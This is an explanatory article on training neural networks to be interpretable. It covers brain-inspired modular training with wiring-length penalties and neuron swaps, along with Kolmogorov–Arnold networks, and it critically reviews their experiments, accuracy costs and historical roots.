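# Wiring-length penalties and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks: training neural networks to be readable

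## What it means to train a network to be readable

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had 62 million of them. People choose the form of the function, the data and the training procedure. The procedure then sets the numbers, without any explanation of what each one does. Interpretability research tries to supply that explanation. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to provide explanations "in understandable terms to a human". The survey counts the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, even though it might overwhelm a developer who tried to read it.

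Most interpretability researchers try to understand networks that have already been trained. A smaller group changes the training, or the network itself, to make the result easier to read. Two examples are brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), from 2023, and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), from 2024. BIMT trains an ordinary network but adds a penalty for long connections. KANs replace the ordinary network's weights with curves.

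### The ordinary network and its training

The ordinary network here is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers in which each neuron receives the output of every neuron in the previous layer. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, σ. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without σ, a stack of layers could compute only what a single layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

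Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard formula for the MLP inside a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. With x for the list of inputs, it reads

$$y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

Each row of the matrix $W_1$ holds the incoming weights of one hidden neuron, $W_2$ holds the outgoing weights, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the biases. For example, a network might have one input, two hidden ReLU neurons with incoming weights 1 and −1, outgoing weights of 1, and no biases. Its output is σ(x) + σ(−x). This gives 3 + 0 for x = 3 and 0 + 3 for x = −3, so the network computes the absolute value of x.

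Nobody sets such weights by hand in practice. Training starts from random ones. A loss function turns the network's errors on the training data into a single number, for instance the average squared gap between its outputs and the right answers. Gradient descent works out how the loss ℓ would change if a given weight w rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

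$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

Here η is the step size. The procedure repeats this step thousands of times or more, and nothing in it depends on whether a person could understand the result.

A researcher who wants something besides accuracy can write it into the loss as a penalty. The simplest example is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights:

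$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda \sum |w|$$

The first term is the prediction loss, and λ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for smaller weights. The L1 penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same force, λ, whether the weight is 5 or 0.005. A penalty on squared weights pulls less as a weight shrinks, so it tends to leave many small weights behind. Under L1, a weight stays nonzero only where the prediction loss pulls back with equal force. The others fall to zero or close to it, and the network becomes sparse, meaning that few of its connections matter. According to Zhang and colleagues, added terms like this, called regularizers, are the most common way to intervene in training to make networks more interpretable.

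### Why a trained MLP is hard to read

Size makes neural networks hard to read, especially the ones people most want to understand. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *KAN*, the paper that introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, that MLPs hold almost all of a transformer's non-embedding parameters and are typically harder to interpret than its attention layers without special tools. But small MLPs are hard to read too.

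One reason is that the order of the neurons in a layer means nothing. In the absolute-value network, swap the two hidden neurons, each with its own weights, and the output becomes σ(−x) + σ(x), which is the same function. The general version takes one line in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). For any reordering π of the hidden neurons,

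$$\sum_j a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma(w_{\pi(j)}^{\top}x + b_{\pi(j)}) = \sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^{\top}x + b_j)$$

where $w_j$ and $a_j$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron j. Both sides add up the same terms. Hecht-Nielsen made the observation in 1990, according to *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026). A hidden layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, all computing the same thing.

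The usual penalties can distinguish between some equivalent networks, but not between those that differ only in the order of neurons within a hidden layer. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. Doing this to both neurons of the absolute-value network raises the L1 penalty from 4 to 20.2 (before the factor λ), so training with L1 would favour the original. Swapping the two neurons leaves the penalty at 4. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) notes that the training objective is invariant to exchanging any two neurons in the same hidden layer of a fully connected network. The paper also contains a theorem by which this symmetry tends to make neurons identical, but identical neurons can still be at opposite ends of the layer.

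Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) start from this symmetry in *Seeing is Believing*, the paper that introduced BIMT. They study modules, which are groups of neurons with dense connections among themselves and few to the rest of the network. A module is functional if it also does a separable job, such as computing one of two unrelated outputs. Brains are highly modular, and Liu et al. conjecture that artificial networks are less so because they have the reordering symmetry and brains do not. In a brain, a longer connection takes more energy and volume and delays the signal more. In an MLP, connecting distant neurons has none of these drawbacks.

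That is a conjecture, and the symmetry alone does not rule out modules, because how densely a group of neurons is connected does not depend on where they are drawn. The paper cites work from 2021 that found some modularity, though imperfect, in networks trained the standard way. The symmetry does imply that nothing in ordinary training pushes the members of a module to sit side by side, so a drawing of the network may look like a tangle even when the network contains modules.

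Single neurons can also be hard to interpret. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated things, a property that researchers call polysemanticity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) includes an example of a neuron that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates the same property in language, where a single neuron may fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context.

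The leading explanation for polysemanticity comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature, in their loose usage, is a property of the input that the network represents. They trained tiny networks to store five features of unequal importance in only two dimensions and varied how often the features were present. With dense features, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that rarely occur together rarely interfere, so a network can store more of them than it has dimensions. As a result, features no longer line up with individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues found that neurons that respond to a single feature are rare in large language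 models, though they called it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks to real ones. Moving neurons around does not cure polysemanticity, because a neuron's position does not change how many features it responds to.

### Passive and active interpretability

In the KAN paper, Liu and colleagues divide research on the inner workings of networks into passive and active. Passive research studies networks trained by standard methods, while active research designs architectures that are readable in themselves or training methods that explicitly encourage readability. They classify KANs as active and cite BIMT as an earlier example. The terms predate both methods, since Zhang and colleagues had already used them to sort approaches by whether they require a change to the architecture or the training process.

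Passive methods work on the networks people actually use. But according to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), their explanations come from a procedure separate from the prediction and may not reflect the model's true reasoning. Active methods tie the explanation to the model's own mechanism, but they may restrict what the model can express and make it less accurate.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) made language models easier to interpret by training transformers in which nearly all weights are exactly zero. For each of several simple tasks, they then looked for the circuit, the smallest part of the network that can still perform the task. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with comparable pretraining loss. Barez and colleagues add that such training needs substantially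 more compute than usual, and that keeping the models interpretable is difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

The line between passive and active approaches is not perfectly sharp. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models jointly with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the sparse model and an existing dense one. If the bridges work well enough, a network designed to be readable could help explain one that was not. BIMT and KANs, as first published, were simply meant to be used in place of ordinary networks.

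### Two methods from one group

Both methods came from Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), with Ziming Liu as first author. BIMT keeps the MLP and changes its training. It gives every neuron a position in space, multiplies each weight's L1 penalty by the length of the connection, and from time to time swaps neurons within a layer when that shortens the wiring. Reordering a layer's neurons now changes the penalty, so the loss no longer has the reordering symmetry. This is meant to bring related neurons together so that a person can see the modules in a drawing. On a small regression problem in the BIMT paper, the L1 penalty alone gave a fairly sparse network that was not modular.

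KANs change the network's architecture. An MLP has adjustable weights on its connections and the same fixed nonlinear function at its neurons, while a KAN has a learned function of one variable on every connection and nodes that only add. This appeals to readers because each learned function can be plotted as a curve, which a scientist may recognise as a sine or a logarithm. However, KANs do not give their hidden nodes a fixed order. *A Graph Meta-Network for Learning on Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* proves that these nodes have the same reordering symmetry as those of MLPs. Liu and colleagues rely on penalties and pruning to make the network small enough to inspect.

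The motives differ as well. The KAN paper is mostly about science, and presents the networks as "collaborators" that help researchers find or rediscover mathematical and physical laws. The BIMT paper gives a safety motive: Liu and colleagues write that interpretable networks "will make AI more controllable, more reliable and safer". They add that such control needs regulation to prevent its misuse. The safety claim is a belief that the paper's experiments, on tasks such as fitting formulas and recognising handwritten digits, do not test. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can identify an internal mechanism, and confirm that it causes a behaviour, without being able to control that behaviour reliably.

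### Four separate questions

People often conflate different claims about readable networks, and can easily mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for another. It helps to separate four questions.

Whether a person can read the trained network depends partly on the person. The KAN paper concedes that scientists in different fields may disagree about which functions are simple, and the reader in its worked examples, a user named Alice, is hypothetical. The BIMT paper judges its own network to be the most interpretable of those it compares, "at least visually".

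A readable picture of a network can be wrong about what the network computes. Barez and colleagues describe an example from another active method, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete. Some neurons did specialise in one recognisable concept. Many of the others, pushed down to low activity, still carried a mixture of features, and a later normalisation step could amplify them again. Anyone who looked only at the strong neurons would have missed part of what the network was doing. The standard way to test a reading is to remove or alter part of the network and check that the output changes as the reading predicts.

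Training a network to be readable can reduce its accuracy or increase the compute it needs, and one can happen without the other. With BIMT, accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, while the error on one formula-fitting task rose about elevenfold, from a very low base. "KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" claims better accuracy than MLPs on small scientific problems, but reports that KANs are usually ten times slower to train than MLPs with the same number of parameters. It describes the slowness as an engineering problem and says that little effort went into fixing it. Such comparisons depend heavily on what is held equal, because two networks with the same number of parameters can need very different amounts of arithmetic.

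The safety motive depends most on whether any of this holds in large models, and neither original paper answers that question. The BIMT paper describes its experiments as small-scale toy problems and leaves language models to future work. The KAN paper limits its claims to small-scale tasks in science. Two years later, Barez and colleagues judged that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated KANs at the scale of large language models.

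## How a wiring-length penalty works

To charge a connection for its length, one has to know where its two ends are, and the neurons of an MLP have no location. Liu and colleagues therefore begin BIMT by placing them in a plane. Each layer becomes a horizontal row of width A with its neurons evenly spaced, and the rows lie one above another, a distance y* apart. If layer i has $n_i$ neurons, its neuron number j sits at

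$$(x_{ij},\,y_{ij}) = (A\,j/n_i,\; i\,y_*)$$

The length of a connection from neuron j in one row to neuron k in the next is the horizontal distance between them plus the gap between the rows:

$$d_{ijk} = |x_{i-1,j} - x_{ik}| + y_*$$

This is the distance a taxi would drive on a grid of streets, though straight-line distance would also work. The formula in the BIMT paper multiplies the horizontal part by A again, although the positions already include it. *Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up on networks that feed their activity back into themselves, applies A only once, which is enough.

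### The penalty

The penalty multiplies the size of each weight by the length of its connection and adds up the results. A bias has no second neuron at its other end, so it counts as having the length of the gap between rows:

$$\ell^w = \sum_{i,j,k} d_{ijk}\,|w_{ijk}|, \qquad \ell^b = \sum_{i,k} y_*\,|b_{ik}|$$

Training then minimises the prediction loss plus λ times both terms:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,(\ell^w + \ell^b)$$

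The link with the ordinary L1 penalty becomes clear if the length is split into its two parts:

$$\ell^w = y_*\sum |w_{ijk}| \;+\; \sum |x_{i-1,j} - x_{ik}|\,|w_{ijk}|$$

The first sum is the L1 penalty times y*, and the second penalizes only sideways distance. When A = 0, all the neurons in a row have the same position, so the second sum vanishes and only the L1 term remains.

The wiring-length penalty pulls each weight toward zero with force λd, where d is the length of the connection, instead of the constant force λ used by plain L1. In their formula-fitting experiments, Liu and colleagues set A = 2 and y* = 0.1. A connection that runs straight up has length 0.1, and one that crosses the full width has length 2.1, so the pull on the long one is 21 times as strong. The long connection keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the prediction a lot. For several other tasks they chose y*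 = 0.5, which reduces the ratio to 5.

Nobody knows the exact wiring cost in a brain, according to *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks*, which also approximates it as distance times connection strength. BIMT does not depend on getting the biology right. The neurons also don't have to lie in a plane, since a different layout changes only the distances in the penalty. For images, Liu and colleagues arrange each layer as a flat grid, so that neighbouring pixels stay neighbours and the whole network fills a three-dimensional block.

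### Why gradient descent needs help

A small network shows what the penalty can and cannot do. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs. Each pair sits at horizontal positions 0 and 2, and y* is 0.1. The four nonzero weights all equal 1. The left input feeds the right hidden neuron, which feeds the left output. The right input feeds the left hidden neuron, which feeds the right output. Each connection crosses to the other side and has length 2 + 0.1 = 2.1, so the wiring cost is 4 × 2.1 = 8.4.

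Swapping the two hidden neurons, each with all its weights, makes every connection run straight up and reduces the wiring-length penalty to 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. As with any reordering, the outputs stay the same, and the plain L1 penalty stays at 4. Under L1 alone, therefore, neurons with related functions end up side by side only by chance.

*Growing Brains* tested this directly on networks trained on 20 simple cognitive tasks. It grouped the neurons by the tasks in which they were active and compared their positions with 10,000 random reshufflings. The groups were significantly more compact than in the reshuffled networks after training with BIMT, but just as scattered after training with L1 or no penalty.

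The wiring-length penalty is lower for the tidy arrangement, but gradient descent may be unable to get there because it changes weights in small steps. Suppose it gives the crossed network a small new weight from the left input to the left hidden neuron. That neuron already carries the right input to the right output, so the new weight contaminates the right output. A small weight from the left hidden neuron to the left output does similar damage, because it adds the right input's signal to the left output. Either change makes the prediction worse and adds to the penalty. The straight routes help only once they are largely built and the crossed ones are largely gone. Gradient descent can shrink the four long weights a little, but then it may stay close to the crossed network in a local minimum, where every small step makes things worse even though a much better network exists further away.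 A swap reaches that better network in one move.

### The swap rule

A layer has far too many possible orders to try them all, so Liu and colleagues concentrate on the neurons that matter most. They score each neuron by the total size of its incoming and outgoing weights:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{p} |w_{ipj}| + \sum_{q} |w_{i+1,jq}|$$

In the small example, each hidden neuron scores 2. Every S training steps, the algorithm takes the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer. For each one, it finds the swap with another neuron in the same layer that would lower the wiring-length penalty most, and makes that swap if any would lower it. Liu and colleagues give the amount of computation as O(nkL) for L layers of n neurons, which matches the number of candidate swaps, since each of the k neurons in each layer has about n possible partners. With k = 6, a layer of 20 neurons has 114 candidates. The check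 uses only the weights, so it needs no training data. With S = 200, a run of 20,000 steps includes about 100 rounds of swaps.

Single swaps can also get stuck. If the small network has a second hidden layer, and its inputs and outputs are fixed, the neurons in both hidden layers can end up in the wrong order. Swapping the neurons in just one layer shortens the connections on one side by as much as it lengthens those on the other, so the rule makes neither swap, although making both would cut the penalty from 8.6 to 0.6. By default, Liu and colleagues also allow swaps of input and output neurons, which avoids this problem. For images, they keep the input pixels in place.

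Transformers allow fewer swaps. An attention layer consists of several heads that work independently, so a neuron can swap only with another in the same head, though two whole heads can also swap. Residual connections are more restrictive, because each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers that all the layers share, and any reordering of that list has to apply to every layer at once. Liu and colleagues also removed layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales the activations, because it works against sparsity. They report that removing it was fine for a transformer with two layers, and leave a more principled solution to later work.

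### The strength of the penalty over time

The penalty's strength, λ, changes during training. For the formula-fitting tasks, Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. For modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 59), they used the same pattern with values a hundred times larger. For MNIST and a small transformer, they raised λ from 0.001 to 0.01, then 0.1, then 0.3, training for 10,000 steps at each value.

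The paper does not explain these choices, but starting with a weak penalty makes sense because the network has to learn something before the penalty can separate useful connections from useless ones. On a toy classification problem with the first schedule, the network mainly fitted the data for the first 1,000 steps and became sparser afterwards. Weakening the penalty at the end probably helps accuracy, because an L1-type penalty shrinks useful weights along with the rest, and lowering λ lets them recover. The user has to tune these settings as well as A, y*, k and S.

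### What each ingredient contributes

Liu and colleagues compared five versions of the training on one problem. From four inputs, a network with two hidden layers had to predict two outputs:

$$y_1 = x_1x_4 + x_2x_3, \qquad y_2 = x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$$

Both outputs need both products, so the natural division of labour is to compute the products separately and combine them at the end.

They judged the results mainly from connectivity graphs, in which each weight is a line, blue if positive and red if negative. The line's thickness is proportional to the weight's size relative to the largest in its layer. The graphs include every weight but look sparse because the thinnest lines are too thin to see.

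L1 alone left no visible modules. Adding the length penalty gave a reasonably readable network, but some long connections remained, which is consistent with gradient descent getting stuck. L1 with swaps, where length affected the swaps but not the gradients, also gave a reasonably readable network. Only the full method produced two clearly separate parallel modules. Its test loss was slightly higher than with no penalty but lower than with L1 alone.

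A line too thin to see in the drawing may still matter to the output, so Liu and colleagues ran a pruning test. They ranked all the weights and biases of each network by size, set those below a threshold to zero, and measured the test loss for a range of thresholds. BIMT and L1 with the length penalty had the lowest loss for a given number of remaining parameters. Both beat L1 alone, which is a standard way to prepare a network for pruning. Because L1 with the length penalty did as well as BIMT, the gain in pruning seems to come from the length penalty, while swaps mostly improve the drawing.

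This evidence is thin because it comes from one small problem and modularity was judged by eye. The L1 network may have been more modular than it looked. In the journal version of the paper, from December 2023, Liu and colleagues also calculated the networks' modularity with a method by the physicist Mark Newman, and BIMT scored highest. Newman's measure depends on which neurons are connected and not on where they sit, so a tidier layout alone cannot explain the score.

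### Where the idea came from

The idea that a penalty on wiring might produce modules is much older than BIMT. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, trace it to Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a founder of neuroscience, in 1899. Jacobs and Jordan (1992) tested it early on in artificial networks, in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*. To study how a brain could become modular as it develops, they trained networks with a built-in bias toward short connections. The networks tended to split tasks into subtasks. Their units also came to respond to limited regions of the input, and took on properties of the brain's maps, where neighbouring neurons handle neighbouring parts of the world.

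One of Jacobs and Jordan's tasks was to recognise what an object is and where it is on a small artificial retina. Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000), in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*, objected that the modules for "what" and "where" seemed to appear only because Jacobs and Jordan had fixed the positions of the units by hand, in a layout that favoured such modules. BIMT is less open to this objection because its swaps let neurons change places during training.

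Clune and colleagues also object that the result failed to replicate with other learning algorithms, citing Bullinaria (2001), *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*. Bullinaria evolved networks for the same task and found that modules appeared when the networks learned from squared errors, but not when they learned from cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. His experiments did not penalize connection length, so they show that modules are not always the best solution to the task, but they do not directly test Jacobs and Jordan's claim. In a later paper, *Understanding the Advantages of Modularity in Neural Systems*, Bullinaria describes simulations with a colleague in which networks grew from simulated stem cells. Modules formed only after the researchers limited how far the connections could reach and moved the outputs for the two tasks apart. Bullinaria considers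 this consistent with Jacobs and Jordan.

Clune and colleagues ran a larger experiment, using evolution instead of learning. Their networks received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to indicate whether both halves contained a pattern of interest. Each network had at most 14 hidden neurons and weights of −2, −1, 1 or 2. A population of 1,000 networks evolved through random mutation for 25,000 generations. In one condition, selection depended only on performance. In the other, selection also penalized the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, but only a quarter of the time. They ran 50 trials of each condition.

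They measured modularity with Newman's Q, which divides a network into the best-fitting modules and compares the number of connections inside them with the number expected by chance. The median Q was 0.42 with the connection cost and 0.18 without it. The left and right inputs fell into different modules in 56% of the trials with the connection cost and in none of the trials without it. The networks evolved with the connection cost also performed better, with a median score of 100% correct, compared with 98% for the others. When the task changed to reporting a pattern on either side, they adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

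Clune and colleagues helped explain this by searching through the possible networks. They found perfect solutions at both high and low modularity, so selection for performance alone would not favour modular networks. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection penalty were all modular. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, later found that penalising connections also leads networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy. Without the penalty, this did not happen even when the task was hierarchical.

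Modules may form without a penalty on length. When Clune and colleagues penalized the number of connections and ignored their length, the results were similar. Bullinaria got modules for the what-and-where task, even with cross-entropy, just by limiting the share of possible connections that a network could have. Once the limit fell to half, almost no hidden neurons served both tasks. Both findings seem to conflict with the BIMT ablation, in which L1 made the network sparse but not visibly modular. However, the tasks differ, and L1 penalizes the size of weights, so it can leave many small connections that a limit on their number would remove. A length penalty certainly adds a preference about where the modules sit, which matters to someone who wants to find them in a picture.

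BIMT turned this idea from biology into a method for training networks with gradients. Clune and colleagues used a penalty that depended on a connection's length but not its weight, and they computed the best position for every hidden neuron before adding up the lengths. BIMT keeps a fixed set of positions and scales the penalty with the weight, so gradient descent can work out how to change every weight at each step, whereas evolution depends on useful mutations. In the journal version, Liu and colleagues claim to be the first to combine a connection penalty with gradient descent for interpretability. Jacobs and Jordan's networks had also learned under a preference for short connections, but for a different purpose. BIMT fits into ordinary training, and its experiments ran on a single Apple M1 processor, usually in minutes and never for more than two hours.

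## What wiring-length penalties revealed in small networks

Liu and colleagues tested BIMT mostly on tasks whose structure they already knew, so they could compare the drawing of a trained network with what the network should contain.

### Formulas

In three of the tasks, a network had to reproduce formulas from inputs drawn at random between −1 and 1. The first task had two outputs with no inputs in common:

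$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$$

The trained network split into two parallel parts, one using $x_2$ and $x_4$ and the other using $x_1$ and $x_3$.

In the second task, the outputs were $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$, so it pays to compute each square once and share it. In one hidden layer only three neurons stayed active, and they corresponded to the three squares. The third formula builds one quantity from another:

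$$y = \sqrt{I}, \qquad I = (x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_3 - x_4)^2$$

Here one layer had a single active neuron, whose activation closely tracked I. The part of the network after it approximated a square root.

These networks were sparse enough for Liu and colleagues to write out the arithmetic. The activation function was SiLU, σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), a smooth relative of ReLU. One network squared its input roughly like this:

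$$x^2 \approx -1.33x + 1.84\,\sigma(1.53x)$$

Near zero, σ(x) is close to x/2 + x²/4. The first term cancels most of the straight-line part and leaves something close to a parabola. But the approximation to x² works only on the range of the training inputs. At x = 3 it gives about 4.4 instead of 9. The drawing doesn't show this limit, so someone who labelled this part "squares x" would be roughly right between −1 and 1 and badly wrong further out.

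### Modular addition and permutations

For addition modulo 59, the network stores a list of 32 trainable numbers, called an embedding, for each number from 0 to 58. An MLP with two hidden layers receives the embeddings of the two numbers to be added. Liu and colleagues trained it on 80% of the data, and it reached 100% accuracy.

The drawing looked like a tree with three roots, each a separate module. In two of the modules, the embeddings of the 59 numbers formed a circle, and in the third they formed a bow tie in three dimensions. A circle suits this task because it can represent numbers as angles, as on a clock face. Adding the angles adds the numbers, and wrapping past the top leaves the remainder. Earlier researchers had found such circles in ordinary networks, but only after processing the embeddings further. With BIMT, the axes of the circles were individual neurons, probably because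 the L1 penalty also applied to the embeddings.

Liu and colleagues then removed the modules one at a time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25%, 29.33% or 33.67%, depending on the module. Guessing would be right 1.7% of the time, so the remaining two modules still carry a lot of information. They compare the arrangement of modules to majority voting for error correction, but the comparison is loose. If three voters each knew the answer, removing one would leave two who still agreed, and accuracy would hardly change. The large drops suggest that each module supplies only part of the evidence. This could be because a single circle gives neighbouring answers almost the same score, which a second circle that arranges the numbers in a different order could separate.

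The permutation task has a similar form. There are 24 ways to reorder four objects, and doing one after another always gives the same result as a single reordering, which the network has to predict. These reorderings form the group S₄. Each reordering can be represented by a 3×3 matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering. Such a representation is faithful if no two reorderings share a matrix.

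The network again reached 100% accuracy, and only 9 of its embedding neurons stayed active. Liu and colleagues write that this agrees exactly with the theory, since a 3×3 matrix has nine entries. However, a result in the paper's appendix weakens the claim. The researchers searched for a linear map from the matrix entries to the learned embeddings, using an error scale where 0 is a perfect fit and 1 is the error from predicting zero everywhere. From each of 100 random starting points, the best fit had an error of 0.56.

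Part of the mismatch comes from one neuron, which takes the value 1 for reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. By a standard theorem of representation theory, no weighted sum of the nine matrix entries can produce that pattern. That leaves eight neurons for nine entries, so the match between the number of neurons and the number of entries may be a coincidence. The penalty favours sparse solutions whether or not they match the textbook representation, and Liu and colleagues conjecture that the network combined several representations into a sparser one. By their measure, about 80 of the 216 numbers in the learned embeddings effectively matter, compared with 108 to 153 for three faithful representations they tried.

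### A transformer and handwritten digits

Liu and colleagues also trained a transformer with two layers and one attention head. It received an example, $x_1$ and $y_1 = w x_1$, followed by a new input $x$, and had to predict $wx$. Because $w$ changed from one sequence to the next, the network had to infer $w$ from the example, which researchers call in-context learning.

The drawing made it easy to see which neurons were active. This helped to locate the information about w but did not reveal how it was encoded. Several of the active neurons correlated with w, but none determined it alone. Pairs of neurons encoded w jointly and non-linearly, whereas earlier research had found linear encoding in transformers trained on this kind of task. The network also performed poorly when the training data included values of $x_1$ near zero, where computing w as $y_1/x_1$ is unreliable.

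On MNIST, the network dropped the pixels at the edges of the images, which are always zero. The output neurons for 1 and 7 ended up next to each other, probably because the digits look alike. Most weights in the middle layer were negative and most in the last layer were positive. Liu and colleagues call this "pattern mismatching", meaning that the absence of a pattern counts as evidence for a digit. They don't know why it happens or whether it is common. The 38 strongest features of the first layer look more complex than simple edge detectors, but Liu and colleagues did not establish what each one detects.

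### The cost in accuracy

The preprint reports either no loss of performance or a "modest" one. For the journal version, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds per task and added L1 alone as a baseline. The table gives the averages, along with Newman's modularity score Q. The losses in the table are prediction errors, so lower is better.

| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT | Q, no penalty | Q, L1 | Q, BIMT |
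|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent formulas (loss) | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Shared squares (loss) | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Square root of a sum (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Toy classification (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Addition modulo 59 (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
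| Permutations (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| In-context regression (loss) | 0.000078 | 0.000072 | 0.00018 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| MNIST (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

"Modest" is a fair description for MNIST. In the preprint, accuracy fell to 98.0%, which meant a third more mistakes, and in the journal version the drop is within the variation between seeds. The word is harder to defend for two of the formulas. In the preprint, the loss rose about eightfold for the shared squares and elevenfold for the square root, and the journal version has similar increases.

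Whether that matters depends on the purpose. For the square root, the typical error (root mean squared error) rose from about 0.011 to 0.036, on outputs between 0 and 2.8. The network is still accurate enough to show how the formula is built, but the increase would be too large for a scientist who wanted a precise stand-in for it. L1 alone raised the error much less on both formulas, so most of the increase seems to come from the length penalty, though this depends on how strong each penalty was. The tasks with 100% accuracy don't reveal much about this loss, because they are so easy that a network could get slightly worse and still score 100%.

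BIMT had the highest modularity score on every task, but on the three formulas L1 alone accounts for roughly three quarters or more of the increase over no penalty. The length penalty and swaps contributed more on permutations, in-context regression and MNIST, though the MNIST network still reached only 0.24.

### Different wiring from nearly identical starts

To see how stable the drawings are, Liu and colleagues trained the modular-addition network again after adding random noise to its initial weights. Noise with a standard deviation of only 10⁻⁶ left the modules mostly in the same positions but considerably changed the wiring between the second layer and the output. They suspect that training has many branching points, where a tiny difference can lead to a different solution.

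The networks varied more with different random seeds but kept a tree-like shape. Most had an odd number of modules, which Liu and colleagues take as support for the voting idea. A small pattern of three first-layer neurons connected to one second-layer neuron also recurred.

A drawing can still be right despite this instability, since an explanation of one network only has to fit that network. The instability matters more to someone studying the task itself, because a single drawing mixes features of the task with features that come from the starting weights. Liu and colleagues say that theory is needed to tell whether two differently wired networks are really equivalent. Without such a theory, the practical remedy is to train several networks and trust the features they share.

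### BIMT and automated circuit discovery

Drawings are useful only for small networks, so BIMT would be more valuable if it also helped automated methods. Nainani (2024) tested this on an MLP for MNIST in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. He used the default settings from Liu and colleagues' code and compared the same five versions of training that they had.

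Activation patching starts with two inputs that differ in one important respect. To find a circuit that detects circles, Nainani paired an 8 with a 3, and a 6 with a 5. He ran the network on the 3, replaced one neuron's activation with its value from the run on the 8, and measured how far the outputs still were from those for the 8. If the replacement brings the outputs closer, the neuron probably helps the network distinguish the two digits. He tried every neuron and built the circuit from those in each layer that brought the outputs closest on average. He used pairs such as 4 and 9 to look for a second circuit that detects straight lines.

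Nainani judged each circuit by the gap between its outputs and those of the full network, and by its sparsity, the share of connections it leaves out. The gaps below are averages with 95% confidence intervals.

| Training | Gap, circles | Gap, lines | Sparsity, circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.6% |
| L1 with length penalty | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.2% |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 96.3% |
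| L1 alone | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.5% |
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% |

BIMT came first on both tasks. Its circle circuit used about a third as many connections as the one from L1 alone, and classified 3s and 8s correctly 97.0% of the time, compared with 96.1%. For lines, however, the gaps for BIMT and L1 alone are nearly the same, so the clearest benefit comes from having a sparsity penalty at all.

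The confidence intervals are also narrower than they should be for a comparison of training methods. Nainani trained one network of each kind and resampled the images 50 times, so the intervals leave out the variation between training runs, a serious omission because the method is so sensitive to its starting weights. The gap also depends on the scale of each network's outputs, so a network with smaller outputs could score better without having a better circuit. A 3 and an 8 differ in more than a closed loop, so "circle detection" is a hypothesis about what the circuit does.

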